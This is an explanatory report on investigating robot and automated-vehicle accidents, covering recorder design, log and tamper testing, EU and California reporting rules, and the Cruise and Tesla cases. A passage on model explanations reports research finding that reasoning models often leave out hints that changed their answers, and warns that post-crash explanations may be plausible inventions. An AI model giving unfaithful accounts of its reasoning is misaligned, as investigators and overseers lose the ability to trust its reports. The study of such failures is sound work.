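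### A robot hits a shelf

Suppose the warehouse robot is driving along an aisle at 1.2 metres per second when it hits a shelf that sticks out into its path. At that speed it needs the stop command at least 0.96 metres before the shelf, which allows for the 0.2 seconds before its brakes take hold. The software may have missed the shelf, the brakes may have acted late, or a remote supervisor may have told the robot to keep going. The log looks like this:

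| Time | Nearest object in the scan | Nearest object the software reported | Command | Sender | Brakes | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14:03:20.00 | 3.00 m | None | Drive | Robot | Off | 1.20 m/s |
| 14:03:21.70 | 0.96 m | None | Drive | Robot | Off | 1.20 m/s |
| 14:03:22.00 | 0.60 m | 0.60 m | Stop | Robot | Off | 1.20 m/s |
| 14:03:22.20 | 0.36 m | 0.36 m | Stop | Robot | On | 1.20 m/s |
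| 14:03:22.55 | Contact | Contact | Stop | Robot | On | 0.85 m/s |

The scanner detected the shelf from 3 metres away, but the software did not report it until the robot was 0.60 metres away, so the stop command came 0.3 seconds too late. The brakes took hold 0.2 seconds after the command, as they should, and every command came from the robot itself. This was a perception error in the software, since the scanner was working.

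If the brakes had been at fault, the software would have reported the shelf early and the robot would have sent its stop command at 21.70, but the brakes would still not have taken hold until 22.20, half a second later. If the supervisor had caused the crash, the software would also have reported the shelf early, but the log would show "drive" commands from the supervisor until 22.00. The robot moves the same way in all three versions and hits the shelf at 0.85 metres per second, so neither footage from a wall camera nor the speed data would show which one happened.

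Without the columns for the object the software reported and the sender of the command, the times still rule out a late brake, and the log still shows a shelf in the scan and a "drive" command. But it no longer shows whether the software missed the shelf or the supervisor overrode the software. Either column would be enough to identify the perception error. Some overlap between fields is therefore worth the extra storage, because a recorder can lose one of them in an accident.

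The full log shows that the software missed the shelf, but not why. Suppose the version entry shows an update that morning. Engineers can replay the stored scans through both versions, and if the old one reports the shelf at 2.9 metres, the robot would have stopped in time without the update. In *Robot Accident Investigation*, Winfield, Winkle and colleagues (2020) recommend this kind of reasoning for robots. They use *why-because analysis*, in which investigators ask whether the accident would still have happened without each suspected cause. The method also covers events that should have happened but didn't, such as a stop command at 21.70.

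The test often reveals more than one cause. Brakes twice as strong would have stopped the robot in the 0.36 metres it had left, so the weaker brakes are also a cause, even though they met their specification. The investigators still have to decide what to change, and Winfield and colleagues argue that they should do so separately from any inquiry into blame, as aviation does, so that staff can report openly what they know.

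### The ethical black box

Larger aircraft have carried flight recorders since 1958. *The case for an ethical black box* (Winfield and Jirotka, 2017) proposed that robots carry an equivalent, which would continuously record sensor data and the robot's internal status. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) set out a draft standard for these recorders in robots that interact with people. Data flow only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder can't affect what the robot does.

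Several parts of the draft would help in the shelf case. It has separate fields for a motor's target and actual positions, a code for each decision with room for a reason, and separate timestamps from the robot's clock and the recorder's. When the storage is full, each new record overwrites the oldest.

However, the draft requires too little to guarantee that a failure can be attributed to a cause. Every field in the robot's operating records is optional except times, a size count and a checksum, so a recorder could comply without storing any movements. The draft requires the recorder's version number but not the robot's. The suggested default for movements and short-range sensors is one record every two seconds. The warehouse robot travels 2.4 metres in that time, so only one or two records would cover the whole shelf collision.

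The sample log in the draft also contains what is probably a typing error. A "Halt" command and a "Run" command have the same time stamp, 08:40:27.100, although the "Run" command appears among records from about ten seconds later. In a real log, an error like that would leave an investigator unable to tell when the robot had started moving again.

IEEE 7001, a voluntary standard on the transparency of autonomous systems, defines levels of transparency from 0 to 5 for each of five groups: users, the general public, certification bodies, accident investigators and expert advisers in legal proceedings. A robot can give its user clear explanations and still keep no records that an investigator can use, so a buyer should ask which level it reaches for investigators.

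### Mock accidents with real investigators

Winfield's group tested the ethical black box by staging accidents and asking people who hadn't seen them to work out what had happened. *A Draft Open Standard for an Ethical Black Box* (Winfield, 2022) describes the first test, held in April 2022. A volunteer playing an injured elderly resident lay on a kitchen floor while a Pepper robot, which should have called for help, wandered about. Two investigators inspected the scene, read the robot's log and interviewed the other volunteers, whose accounts weren't always reliable. The investigators correctly deduced the robot's role. Winfield didn't publish their detailed findings because he wanted to use the scenario again.

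An earlier, fictional version of the same accident shows that an investigator may have to look for what is missing from a log. Winfield and colleagues imagined a log that had no entry for the resident's fall, but showed that the robot had lost its connection to the home's central hub and had repeatedly asked aloud for help with the connection. The robot's fall detection depended on sensors that reached it through the hub, so the missing entry didn't mean there had been no fall.

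*A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes a second staged accident, held in February 2024. A volunteer called "Paul" wore a powered upper-body suit while lifting boxes in a mock warehouse. Paul got into a scuffle with a co-worker, who fell. Later, working alone, Paul collapsed under a box when the suit froze. The recorder stored 12 values once a second, but an unplanned fault that day kept the muscle sensor readings out of the log.

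The investigators couldn't establish whether Paul had pushed his co-worker. The log showed no arm movement by the suit during the scuffle, which suggested that he hadn't, but they had little confidence in this conclusion without the muscle data. In the second accident, every value in the log fell to zero, and they concluded with high confidence that the suit had lost power. The organisers had in fact disconnected it.

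Winfield and colleagues call the zeros unambiguous evidence of the power loss, but they also report that an all-zero record could mean the recorder failed. It is safer to allow for both. They recommend a *heartbeat*, a regular entry confirming that the robot has power and is working. If the heartbeat also stops, the robot itself has probably failed. If it continues while the other values are zero, the investigator should suspect the sensors or the recorder.

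The two investigators found the raw data hard to read and wanted a tool that could plot or replay it. They also wished they had read the log before the interviews so they could have asked better questions, but warned that a log can mislead because it is persuasive yet incomplete.

These trials are encouraging, but there were only two. Carl Macrae, the lead investigator in the second, had co-written the group's 2020 paper on how to investigate robot accidents. In both trials the investigators could question witnesses, so the results don't show how much they could have learned from the log alone.

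### The driving recorder in UN Regulation 185

UN Regulation 185 has an annex on recorders for driverless cars. GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD guidance document*, a summary of guidance from April 2026, describes two kinds of record. One is a list of time-stamped events, such as turning automated driving on or off, leaving the operating domain or starting a fallback. The other is a detailed series of measurements, including the vehicle's motion and sensor information, around a *triggering event* such as a collision.

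Ordinary cars already have crash recorders, but these typically save data only if a crash is severe enough to set off the airbags. Chen and Hynd (2025), in *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, point out that a collision with a pedestrian or cyclist may not be that severe. They advised the British government on which data a recorder for automated vehicles needs to save, and justified each item with a hypothetical incident that nobody could reconstruct without it. In Britain, the record of who was in control will also help to decide who is liable. If the automated system was driving, the company behind it is responsible, not the person in the car.

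Camera images are mandatory from seven seconds before the trigger to seven seconds after it, according to GlobalAutoRegs' summary of a correction proposed in April 2026. The site also reports that the version adopted in June changed the recording requirements further, so testers should take the exact window from the final text.

Seven seconds of pictures before impact would have covered the fatal Uber crash, in which 5.6 seconds passed between first detection and impact. That may be too short for a failed handoff under Regulation 157, where the car waits at least ten seconds after asking the driver to take over. If the car then hits something, the pictures start after the request, and the investigator has to rely on the list of events for what happened earlier. If a camera froze 20 seconds before a crash, the record would contain 14 seconds of identical pictures, which would show that the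 camera had frozen but not when.

The detailed record also depends on a trigger that goes off at the right moment. GlobalAutoRegs' *Time-series data-recording triggers for heavy vehicles* (2026) summarises a complaint from carmakers and parts suppliers that the triggers for lorries and buses (a sudden slowdown, a vehicle's last stop and the activation of a safety system) are unreliable signs of a crash, so the saved window may miss the crash altogether. They also say the slowdown trigger is too sensitive for a record meant to last several months. The companies have a stake in this because they would have to build whatever the rules require, but their objection is sound. A tester can check it by staging a collision, braking hard 50 times and seeing whether the collision is still in memory.

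Near misses may leave no detailed record. In March 2026, the UN working group on recorders was still discussing what a near miss is and how recording one would improve safety, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The first version of the regulation also doesn't address remote assistance (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). If a robotaxi waits at a dark traffic light for a late answer from remote assistance, as some did in San Francisco, its recorder might log no collision, no fallback and no advice. The operator would need to keep a separate log of the request, the answer and the time of each, using a clock synchronized with the car's.

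### Recording people who never agreed to it

A recorder with cameras also collects data about passengers, passers-by and workers, many of whom never agreed to it. A log of each remote supervisor's commands could become a tool for monitoring staff. Lawmakers have taken these privacy risks seriously. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a Supplement 1 to the 02 series of amendments* (2026) describes a rule under which ordinary crash recorders leave out the vehicle's identity, its location, information about its user, and the date and time of the event. For driverless cars, draft guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs would let people see on the car's display whether automated driving was on or off, but restrict access to the time stamps to protect personal data.

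The objection justifies limits on what a recorder keeps and who can read it, but leaving out the time would make many failures impossible to attribute. The shelf case depends on differences of 0.3 seconds between entries, but not on anybody's name. A warehouse could log "supervisor 2" and keep the list of names elsewhere. It could overwrite ordinary footage within hours, preserve only the minutes around an incident, and record who opens the file. Blurring faces is usually harmless too, but it can destroy evidence of whether a pedestrian was looking at the car.

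### What EU law requires

Two EU laws set minimum periods for keeping some of these records. The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, and the AI Act's logging duties for high-risk systems take effect later.

| Law | What to keep | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation | Data on interventions, and the versions of safety software uploaded after the machine went on the market | 5 years after the upload |
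| Machinery Regulation | Data on the safety decisions of machines with "self-evolving" behaviour | 1 year after collection |
| AI Act | Automatic logs of high-risk AI systems | At least 6 months |

The one-year rule covers only software that performs a safety function, so a model that only plans routes may fall outside it. A model that stops learning before the robot leaves the factory may also fall outside it, depending on how authorities read "self-evolving". The regulation provides for these records so that a manufacturer can prove to a national authority that its machine complies. A warehouse that wants the data for its own investigations should therefore make access to it a term of the purchase contract.

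Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. Articles 19 and 26 require the system's provider and the organisation that uses it to keep those logs for at least six months. Amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The later date is for AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules, which includes most of the robots discussed here. Article 12 may not apply directly to every machine, since approved road vehicles, for example, follow separate legislation, so manufacturers should check the amended text.

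A company could meet all these duties and still be unable to explain why its robot hit a shelf. Article 12 sets out the purposes of the logs, such as identifying situations that may create a risk. It doesn't specify which fields to record or how often, except for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features.

### Testing a log with an investigator who wasn't there

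The most direct way to test a record is to have someone use it. One person injects a fault, and another, who didn't see the run, has to identify the fault from the log alone.

Suppose a tester prepares 24 runs of the warehouse robot, four for each of six conditions: a missed shelf, a late brake, a bad remote command, a frozen scan, a wrong map and no fault. The tester shuffles the runs and removes every trace of the injection software from the logs. For each run, the investigator names the fault, says when it began and points to the log entries that support the answer, or answers "can't tell". Random guessing would identify about four of the 24 runs correctly.

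If the investigator gets 18 right, answers "can't tell" four times and gets two wrong, the two wrong answers deserve the most attention because they would lead a technician to replace a working brake and leave the real fault in place. The four "can't tell" answers show which fields to add. Repeating the test with one field hidden at a time shows which ones the investigator needs. Those results also help answer objections about storage costs or privacy.

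The investigator should use the same tools as the people who will investigate real accidents, because a manufacturer's engineer with private software and years of experience will probably do better than a warehouse technician with a spreadsheet. The tester can then give the investigator some witness statements and count how many answers change. If confident but mistaken witnesses often persuade the investigator to abandon correct answers, the log may need a clearer display rather than more data.

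### Power loss, full storage, drifting clocks and altered files

A record that works in ordinary runs can still fail in an accident, so the recorder needs faults of its own.

**Power loss.** The tester cuts the robot's power while it is moving and checks the time of the last readable entry. Many computers hold data in temporary memory and write it to permanent storage every few seconds. If the recorder writes every five seconds, a power cut could erase the whole record of the shelf collision, which took 2.55 seconds. A small backup battery or capacitor can give the recorder time to finish writing. The tester should repeat the cut at least 20 times, because a cut can damage the whole file if it comes during a write but may do no harm otherwise. Recorders in vehicles may also have to survive a fire, but the UN working group had not decided whether to require fire-resistant storage when it met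 in February 2026.

**Full storage.** A recorder that has 32 gigabytes of storage and writes 2 megabytes a second starts overwriting its oldest data after about four and a half hours. The record of a collision at the start of a shift could be gone before the technician arrives at the end of it. The recorder should therefore protect the data from around the time of an incident from being overwritten. To test this, the tester fills the storage, stages a collision, lets the robot work for another full shift and then checks whether the collision record is still there. The tester should also fill the storage with protected incident records to find out whether the recorder refuses the next one, erases an old one or crashes the robot's software.

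**Clock drift.** In the late-brake version of the shelf case, the command comes at 21.70 and the brakes take hold at 22.20. If the brake controller's own clock is 0.3 seconds behind, the log shows the brakes taking hold at 21.90, a normal delay of 0.2 seconds, and the fault doesn't appear. A clock that loses 20 millionths of a second every second falls that far behind in about four hours. The tester can set one clock wrong on purpose and check that the recorder detects and stores the difference. An event that every part of the robot can register, such as a tap on the body that shows up in the motion sensors and on camera, gives an independent check of the clocks.

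The draft standard for the ethical black box gives each record a checksum, a short number calculated from its contents. The checksum detects accidental damage, but it is non-cryptographic, and anyone who edits a record can calculate a new one. A stronger design uses a *hash chain*, in which each record includes a cryptographic fingerprint of the one before it, so changing one entry breaks every later link. The recorder also signs the records with a secret key, because otherwise a forger could rebuild the whole chain.

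To test whether a robot's log reveals tampering, a tester changes a recorded distance from 0.60 to 2.00 metres, deletes an entry from the middle, cuts off the last ten seconds, and swaps the file for one from the day before. The checking software should detect all four changes. A hash chain alone misses the cut at the end because the remaining links are intact, so the recorder should regularly send its latest hash to a separate computer. These checks don't help if a company hands over an authentic file but leaves out the important part. An omission of this kind was at issue in the 2023 dispute between Cruise and its regulators.

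### When the model can't show its reasons

A complete log can show why some robots decided as they did. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) considers robots with an ethical governor, a component that reasons about whether an action is acceptable. The paper claims that a record of the governor's internal states would show an investigator "exactly why" the robot decided wrongly. That is reasonable if the governor works through explicit rules, because the log can then show, for example, that rule 12 applied, that it gave turning left a higher score than stopping, and that the score for stopping was wrong.

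A vision-language-action model produces movements through billions of small calculations, so no single rule or calculation accounts for what the robot does. A log can store the exact picture, instruction and movement without showing whether the robot drove at a shelf because of glare on the floor, an unusual shelf colour or the wording of the instruction. Storing the model's hidden states can help, since monitors such as SAFE use them to predict failures, but a high failure score doesn't show the cause either.

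Some models also write an explanation, such as "the aisle ahead is clear". If the robot's software used that sentence to choose the next movement, it belongs in the record as a step in the decision, but it is weak evidence of what caused the movement. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), the AI company Anthropic added hints to test questions and looked at cases where a hint had changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning in 25% of those cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Those were text models from early 2025, so the percentages may not apply to current robots, but the result is a good reason to check an explanation before relying on it. An explanation requested after a crash is even weaker evidence, because the model may produce a plausible account from the same log the investigator is reading.

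Investigators can check a model's explanation of a robot's action against other evidence. Suppose a robot swerved into a shelf and its model wrote that it was avoiding a person on the left. Investigators can remove the person from the stored picture and run the model again. If the model still outputs a swerve, the person wasn't the reason.

The same method can find causes missing from the model's own explanation. Many models' outputs are partly random, so an engineer needs to run each version of the picture many times. If the model drives at the shelf in 88 of 100 runs with the original picture and in 3 of 100 after the engineer removes the glare from the floor, the glare probably contributed to the crash. The engineer should also edit a patch of the same size elsewhere in the picture, because any edit might change the model's behavior. This is the counterfactual test from why-because analysis,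 applied to a neural network. The warehouse can use the result to decide whether to change its lighting, or the manufacturer to decide whether to retrain the model, even if nobody can explain how the glare had that effect inside the network.

Such replays need the original sensor data, the exact version of the model, its settings and, if possible, the starting value for its random choices. A summary such as "nearest object: 0.60 m" is enough to distinguish a perception error from late braking, but it can't be used to rerun a vision model. A robot that relies on a learned model should therefore lock the full images from around an incident. Its manufacturer should keep every model version still in use, and keep each retired version for as long as it keeps the logs that version produced.

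## Reporting incidents to regulators and the public

Even if a manufacturer keeps every log and model version, regulators and the public usually find out what its robot did only if the company files a report. The reporting rules determine which failures the company has to disclose.

### How a reporting scheme works

A reporting scheme has to specify what triggers a report, who files it, how soon, what it contains and who may read it. Each choice leaves out some information. If only an injury triggers a report, nobody reports a robot that misses a worker by a centimetre. If the employer has to file, the report may describe the injury well but contain little about the robot's software, because the employer doesn't have its records.

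Reporting deadlines usually run from the moment the company learns of an event. This is sensible, since nobody can report what they don't know about, but a silent failure may never trigger a deadline, and a company with poor monitoring has less to report than one with good monitoring.

The table compares six schemes. The first row describes the June 2025 version of the Standing General Order, NHTSA's crash-reporting order for automated vehicles, because California's rules refer to that version. NHTSA can amend the order, so companies should check the current text before filing.

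| Scheme | What triggers a report | Who files, and how soon | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal crash order | A crash with automated driving in use up to 30 seconds before, if it causes a death, hospital treatment, an airbag deployment, a tow or a strike on a pedestrian or cyclist. Also lesser crashes with over $1,000 of damage | The manufacturer or operator, within 5 days for serious crashes and monthly for the rest | The public, except for details the company claims are confidential |
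| California's 2026 rules | The same crashes, plus immobilisations, system failures and, in tests, hard braking | The permit holder, by the federal deadlines for crashes and monthly or quarterly for most other events | The state, and possibly the public in redacted form |
| UN Regulation 185 (not yet in force) | Safety-relevant events in service, which in the April draft included a failure to reach the mitigated risk condition | The manufacturer, promptly for serious events and periodically for the rest (the final text sets the deadlines) | The approval authority |
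| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental-rights duties | The AI system's provider, within 15 days, or 10 for a death and 2 for critical infrastructure | The national authority |
| US workplace-injury reports | A worker's death, admission to hospital, amputation or loss of an eye | The employer, within 8 hours for a death and 24 for the others | OSHA, which publishes data on severe injuries |
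| US medical-device reports | Death, serious injury, or a malfunction likely to cause either if it happened again | The manufacturer, within 30 days, or 5 working days if urgent. Hospitals have 10 working days for deaths and serious injuries | The Food and Drug Administration, which runs a public database |

Most failures of ordinary robots fall outside all six. In the United States, if the warehouse robot hits a rack, its owner doesn't have to tell a regulator. If it breaks a worker's wrist and the hospital sends her home the same day, the employer normally records the injury in its own log but doesn't have to call OSHA. If the hospital admits her for treatment, the employer must report it to OSHA within 24 hours. Even then, OSHA asks for a brief description of the incident but not the robot's software version or its last scan.

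Surgical robots have the broadest reporting requirement, because a malfunction may have to be reported even when nobody is hurt. A separate US rule gives pilots of small drones ten days to report a serious injury, a loss of consciousness or more than $500 of damage to somebody else's property. Delivery robots that travel on the pavement usually aren't motor vehicles, so the federal crash-reporting order doesn't cover them.

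Article 73 of the EU AI Act could eventually cover some ordinary robots. It applies only to high-risk AI systems, so in practice its start is delayed until December 2027 or August 2028, like that of the Act's logging duties. Most reports about medical devices will continue under the existing device rules. A robot manufacturer should check whether the amended text treats its machine as high-risk.

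### Why California dropped disengagement counts

Until 2026, companies that tested automated cars in California filed yearly reports of *disengagements*. The California State Assembly describes these as occasions when the automated driving switched off because of a failure, or when the test driver had to take over for safety. Journalists often used the reports to rank companies by miles per disengagement.

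The April 2026 rules ended these reports. According to its *Final Statement of Reasons*, the California DMV accepted the industry's argument that drivers often disengage the system for routine or discretionary reasons that don't indicate a failure.

The count could mislead. In an invented example, two companies each drive 100,000 test miles. Company A tells its drivers to take over whenever they have doubts, and company B tells them to wait until they are sure.

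| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Takeovers | 50 | 10 |
| Takeovers caused by a system failure | 5 | 8 |
| Miles per takeover | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Miles per system failure | 20,000 | 12,500 |

Company B looks five times better in the league table, although its software failed more often and its drivers took more risks. A company could also improve its figure by testing on quiet suburban streets.

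The old reports covered only test permits. Companies with a deployment permit, which they need for a paid service, didn't have to file them, although Waymo drove 32.3 million miles with passengers in California between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025.

Even so, the state gave up some useful detail. Deleted passages in the California DMV's *Express Terms*, a marked-up draft, would have kept disengagement reports and made them monthly. They would also have required more detail than the replacement reports do, with the software version and a specific cause, such as an error in perception or in predicting what other road users would do.

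### Immobilisations and system failures

Companies now report immobilisations for driverless cars, and system failures for cars with a person ready to take over. Test fleets report monthly and deployed fleets quarterly. A company with nothing to report must say so, so that the regulator can tell a period without incidents from a missing report.

There is little data yet. Test fleets had to start reporting 120 days after the rules took effect, which was 26 August 2026 if the 120 days ran from the day of adoption. On the same assumption, the first reports for deployed fleets cover July to September.

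California counts a stop as an immobilisation only if a driverless car is stuck in an active lane of a public road until somebody retrieves it or drives it, at the scene or remotely. The report has these fields:

| Field | What it can show |
|---|---|
| Date, time and coordinates | Whether stops cluster in one place or during one outage |
| Vehicle identification number | Whether the same car keeps failing |
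| Speed limit | How fast the surrounding traffic was likely to be |
| Minutes until a person drove the car | How long help took |
| What the company tried first | Whether the car's software or remote assistance failed to move it |
| How the car left the lane | Whether the company, a firefighter or a tow truck had to move it |
| Whether it blocked an emergency vehicle or a police or fire station, interfered with an emergency scene, or stood on rail tracks | Whether the stop put other people at risk |
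| Whether other immobilised cars from the same company were blocking a lane within 50 metres | Whether the cars failed as a group |

The form has no field for why the car stopped. In 2023, activists immobilised robotaxis by placing traffic cones on their hoods, and a prank like that could produce the same entry as a computer crash. Without the software version, a reader also can't tell whether the stops began after an update. The department can ask a company for more information, but it first has to notice that an entry needs explaining.

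The definition also leaves out long stops that end without anyone driving or retrieving the car. By Waymo's own figures, only about 4% of the long stops in the San Francisco blackout would have qualified. Qualifying stops are timed only until a person drives the car, which may be some time before the lane is clear.

The California DMV requires companies to report each case in which a test driver took over because of a *system failure*, which is a malfunction in the automated driving system or elsewhere in the vehicle that prevents the system from reliably doing its part of the driving. (The rules use the term "dynamic driving task performance relevant system failure".) For each case, the company must give the time, the place, a category of cause and a description that a non-technical person can understand. It must report a case even if its simulation predicts that no crash would have followed.

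This rule doesn't require a report if the test driver notices nothing and doesn't take over. Companies also have some freedom to decide what counts as a malfunction. Suppose a car misjudges a cyclist's speed and the test driver brakes. One company may report a perception failure, while another argues that every part worked as designed and the driver was being careful. The department could measure how much companies differ by sending them all the same 20 recordings and asking which ones they would report.

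Reporting rules for deployed cars are less strict if the cars are privately owned. California DMV's *Order to Adopt* requires manufacturers to report each immobilisation or system failure in such a car once they receive notice of it, but they may leave out the date, time, location and vehicle number. Omitting these details protects the owner's privacy but also prevents anyone from matching the entry to a police report.

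### Hard braking

Companies with test permits also have to report hard braking. This works as a rough, automatic near-miss report, because nobody has to judge whether the event was dangerous. The requirement applies when the car is driving itself on a road with a speed limit of 35 miles per hour or more. An event counts if the car brakes harder than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second and slows by at least 3 metres per second.

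| Braking, in metres per second squared | Duration | Speed lost | Reported? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5 | 0.5 s | 2.75 m/s | No, the car loses too little speed |
| 6 | 0.5 s | 3 m/s | Yes |
| 9 | 0.4 s | 3.6 m/s | No, the braking is too short |

The report includes the type of object that triggered the braking, its distance and the *closing speed*, which is how fast the gap was shrinking. These figures help to show whether the car needed to brake so hard. If the object keeps its speed, the braking needed to avoid it is

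needed braking = closing speed² ÷ (2 × distance)

If the car is closing at 12 metres per second on an object 12 metres away, it has to brake hard, at 6 metres per second squared, to stop in time. If the object is 40 metres away, braking at 1.8 metres per second squared is enough. A hard stop at that distance suggests a false alarm or a badly tuned brake, unless the object is slowing down too.

The form also has an option for cases where the car braked without recognising any object. Such stops can lead to rear-end collisions. NHTSA opened an investigation into inappropriate hard braking by Cruise's cars in December 2022 and closed it in August 2024 after a software recall.

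Hard braking is sometimes the right response, such as when a child runs into the road, so a high count of hard-braking events isn't necessarily bad. Companies argued that the first proposal would capture many harmless manoeuvres and mislead the public, and the department narrowed it. The speed limit condition makes sense for rear-end collisions, which are more dangerous on faster roads, but it excludes many city streets where people walk and cycle. Fleets operating under a deployment permit don't have to report braking at all.

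### The Cruise crash of 2 October 2023

The Cruise case shows that a company can have good records of a crash and still fail to tell regulators what happened. The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated Cruise's response on the company's behalf, and the consultancy Exponent analysed the crash. Cruise published both reports in January 2024.

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a woman who was crossing a street in San Francisco. The impact threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, and the driver fled. The robotaxi braked but hit her at about 19 miles per hour, ran over her and stopped.

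The robotaxi then moved again. Exponent found that the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact. Cruise had programmed its cars to pull out of traffic after that kind of collision, so the robotaxi headed for the side of the road with the woman trapped underneath. It dragged her about 20 feet and reached roughly 7 miles per hour before its final stop. One of its cameras had her legs in view, but the software didn't keep track of her. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have realised that the car had hit something and wouldn't have driven on without checking.

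The pullover was a fallback that would have been reasonable after a minor scrape. A tester can check for this failure by placing a soft dummy under a stopped car on a closed track, simulating a side impact and seeing whether the car stays still.

Cruise staff met city, state and federal officials the next day. By then, according to Quinn Emanuel, more than 100 employees knew that the car had dragged the woman, but nobody at the meetings told the officials. Staff planned to show the video without explaining it. In some meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the whole video clearly, and the staff didn't describe what was missing.

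When the California DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, it said the video it saw at a meeting on 3 October had ended at the first stop. The department said it learned of the second movement from another government agency and received the full video on 13 October. Cruise maintained that it had shown the full video at the meeting.

Cruise did not say in its first reports to NHTSA, or in its early statements to journalists, that its robotaxi had dragged a pedestrian. The statements to journalists emphasised the human driver who had caused the first collision.

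Quinn Emanuel, whose investigation Cruise paid for, found no evidence that the company's leaders or employees had set out to deceive regulators. It blamed poor leadership, bad judgement and an "us versus them" attitude. In November 2024, Cruise admitted in an agreement with federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation, and accepted a $500,000 fine. That admission is hard to reconcile with a simple failure of communication. NHTSA had separately imposed a $1.5 million penalty on Cruise over the incomplete crash reports.

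California's new rules address part of the problem. The department can suspend a deployment permit if a company submits incorrect or misleading information in any report. It can also shrink a fleet or restrict its hours. Before 2026 it could only suspend or revoke a permit, so in August 2023, after Cruise cars had blocked emergency responders and one had collided with a fire engine, it had to negotiate a voluntary 50% cut in the fleet.

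But the rules still focus on the time before a crash. They require cars to store at least 30 seconds of sensor data from before a collision, and the examples of extra data the department may request cover the same period. In the Cruise case, those 30 seconds would have ended before the dragging began. The examples aren't exhaustive, so the department can ask for later footage. It should always request footage that runs until the car has come to its final stop and nobody is in danger.

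Companies can also test their incident reporting with a staged collision. A tester has a car hit a dummy on a closed track and then move again, and gives the recording to the staff who normally write to regulators. Someone who has seen only their report then draws the car's path. If the drawing leaves out the second movement, the report has failed, even if the staff filed it quickly.

### Tesla's missing narratives

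Tesla filed its federal crash reports but asked NHTSA to withhold parts of them as confidential business information. The withheld parts included the *narrative*, a short description of what happened. The public could see basic facts about a crash, such as the date and city, but often not how it happened.

NHTSA's data included the narratives for the first time in 2026. Engadget, citing TechCrunch's reading of them, reports that two robotaxis clipped the mirrors of other vehicles and one hit a dog, which survived. The narratives also revealed the two crashes in Austin in which a remote operator was driving.

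That last detail changes what an engineer should do next. If the software drives into a fence, its developers need to fix the software, but if a remote operator does, the company has to look at the operator's training, the video delay and the automatic brakes. Without the narrative, a reader would probably have blamed the automated driving system for both crashes, so the redaction made Tesla's software look worse and hid the risk of remote driving.

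None of these descriptions looks like a valuable trade secret. Other reports may have contained more sensitive details, but a company could remove a sensor specification and still disclose that a person was steering.

### What to publish

Companies have some good reasons to keep parts of a report confidential. A detailed account of a failure can show competitors how a system works and help people misuse the machine. In California, some commenters warned that publishing instructions for overriding a driverless car could create safety risks. Reports may also identify injured people. Raw counts can mislead, as counts of disengagements did. A company that expects bad headlines may also interpret its reporting duties as narrowly as it can.

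The main argument for publishing incident reports is that regulators miss incidents, or details of them. The California DMV knew of immobilisations only from social media and news reports, according to the Assembly, and by its own account it learned what the Cruise car had done only through another agency. Published reports let cities, journalists and researchers compare a company's account with what they saw. They also let other manufacturers look for the same fault in their own machines. People who share the road with a test car never agreed to take part in the test, so they have a fair claim to know how it is going.

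As a compromise, California requires a company to mark what it considers confidential, justify each redaction and supply a redacted version, which the public may be able to obtain under the state's public records law. How well this works will depend on how closely the department checks the justifications.

A better rule would list the facts a company can never redact. For a crash, these could include who or what was driving, how fast the car was going, what it hit, whether it moved afterwards and who was hurt. These facts would have exposed the omission in the Cruise case and explained the two remote-driving crashes at Tesla, without revealing any source code. Software details, raw sensor data and names could stay with the regulator.

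### What aviation does with near misses

Aviation has a separate reporting system for near misses. In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, D.C., after its crew misunderstood their clearance to approach the airport. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly avoided a crash. United had warned its pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's.

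The United States set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and others can voluntarily report a mistake or a hazard. The reports go to NASA rather than the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which punishes violations. NASA's staff remove the names, look for hazards that need an urgent warning and publish the reports in a searchable database.

The FAA doesn't use these reports to punish the people who file them. If the agency learns of a violation in another way, it can still record it but will generally waive the penalty, as long as the mistake was unintentional and the person reported it within ten days. This protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes.

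A similar system for robots could collect what automatic reports miss. A test driver might report that a car often hesitates at one junction, or a warehouse worker that colleagues tape over a sensor to stop false alarms. Neither problem involves a crash, an immobilisation or hard braking. The employee may be the only person who knows about the problem, and may fear losing their job for reporting it.

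But aviation's example doesn't justify keeping accidents secret. The Cruise crash seriously injured someone, so a scheme with aviation's exclusions wouldn't have protected the company's report. The FAA's promise also protects individuals who admit their own mistakes, which is different from letting a company hide a defect in its product. Robot regulators could protect employees who report near misses and still publish the basic facts of every crash.

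Voluntary reports can't show how often something happens. If reports about one junction double, the junction may have become more dangerous, or a newsletter may have encouraged people to write in. Voluntary reports are mainly useful for discovering kinds of failure that nobody had thought to count, which testers can then inject in tests.

### What the counts can't show

The Assembly reports that companies told NHTSA about 927 crashes of automated vehicles in 12 months. That count includes crashes that other drivers caused, so it isn't a count of the automated vehicles' mistakes. Since 2021, companies have reported two deaths and 218 crashes with injuries, of which 183 were minor and seven serious.

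Such counts are of little use for judging safety without mileage. Companies have reported 1,352 crashes in California and 435 in Arizona, but the federal order doesn't require them to report the miles driven in each state. California now requires mileage reports, so readers will be able to calculate immobilisations per million miles. Those rates can still be misleading, because a mile on an empty road at night is easier than a mile in city traffic.

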